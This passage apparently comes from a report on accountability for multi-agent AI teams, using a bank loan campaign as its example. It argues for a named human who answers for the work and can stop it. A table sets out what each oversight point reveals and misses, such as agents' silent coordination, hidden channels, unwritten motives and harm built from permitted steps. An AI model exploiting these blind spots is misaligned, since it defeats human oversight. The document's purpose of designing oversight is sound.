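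Inside one company, a likelier danger is that nobody can find the person who made the decision. The arena's VIPs had this problem when their car park closed, and a customer who complained about the loan letter could easily have it too. The bank employee could say that the agents chose whom to target, the software's developer could say that the employee set the task, and the compliance department could say that an agent had approved the letter. All three statements would be true whether or not the team is called an organisation.

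The bank can prevent this by naming, before the team starts work, a person who will answer for the campaign and can stop it. That person would combine responsibility with authority, as Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead did. The agent lead can't fill this role, because a customer can't complain to it or take it to court.

Calling the team an organisation may even make it harder for the company that designed it to avoid blame, since people generally expect whoever designs an organisation to answer for its structure. If the company makes no agent responsible for safety, it has chosen that structure and may be blamed for it.

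The person in charge still has to decide where to look, and each place for oversight has its own blind spots.

| Place for oversight | What an overseer can see there | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Promises, objections and open agreements | Silent coordination, channels nobody knows about, and most omissions | Computing, plus people's time on false alarms |
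| Shared files | The plan that agents actually follow | What its author left out, unless somebody compares it with the messages | Storing every version and comparing them |
| Private reasoning | Some of an agent's motives | Influences that the model doesn't write down | A great deal of extra text, which outsiders often can't get |
| Tool calls and permissions | Actions, early enough to block them | Harmful advice, and harm from a series of permitted steps | Writing the rules, delays and tired reviewers |
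| Roles and access to information | Whether any agent is responsible for the whole job | Poor judgement by that agent, and mistakes that copies of a model share | Extra agents and sometimes too much caution; 29 cents a document in Waites's system |
| Logs kept for later | Events that an investigator can reconstruct | Whatever the company chose not to record | About 32 person-hours to set up at one company, plus the risk to privacy |
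| Named people | What the work is for and how it affects outsiders | Anything that never reaches them | Staff time, and slower work when they have to approve it |
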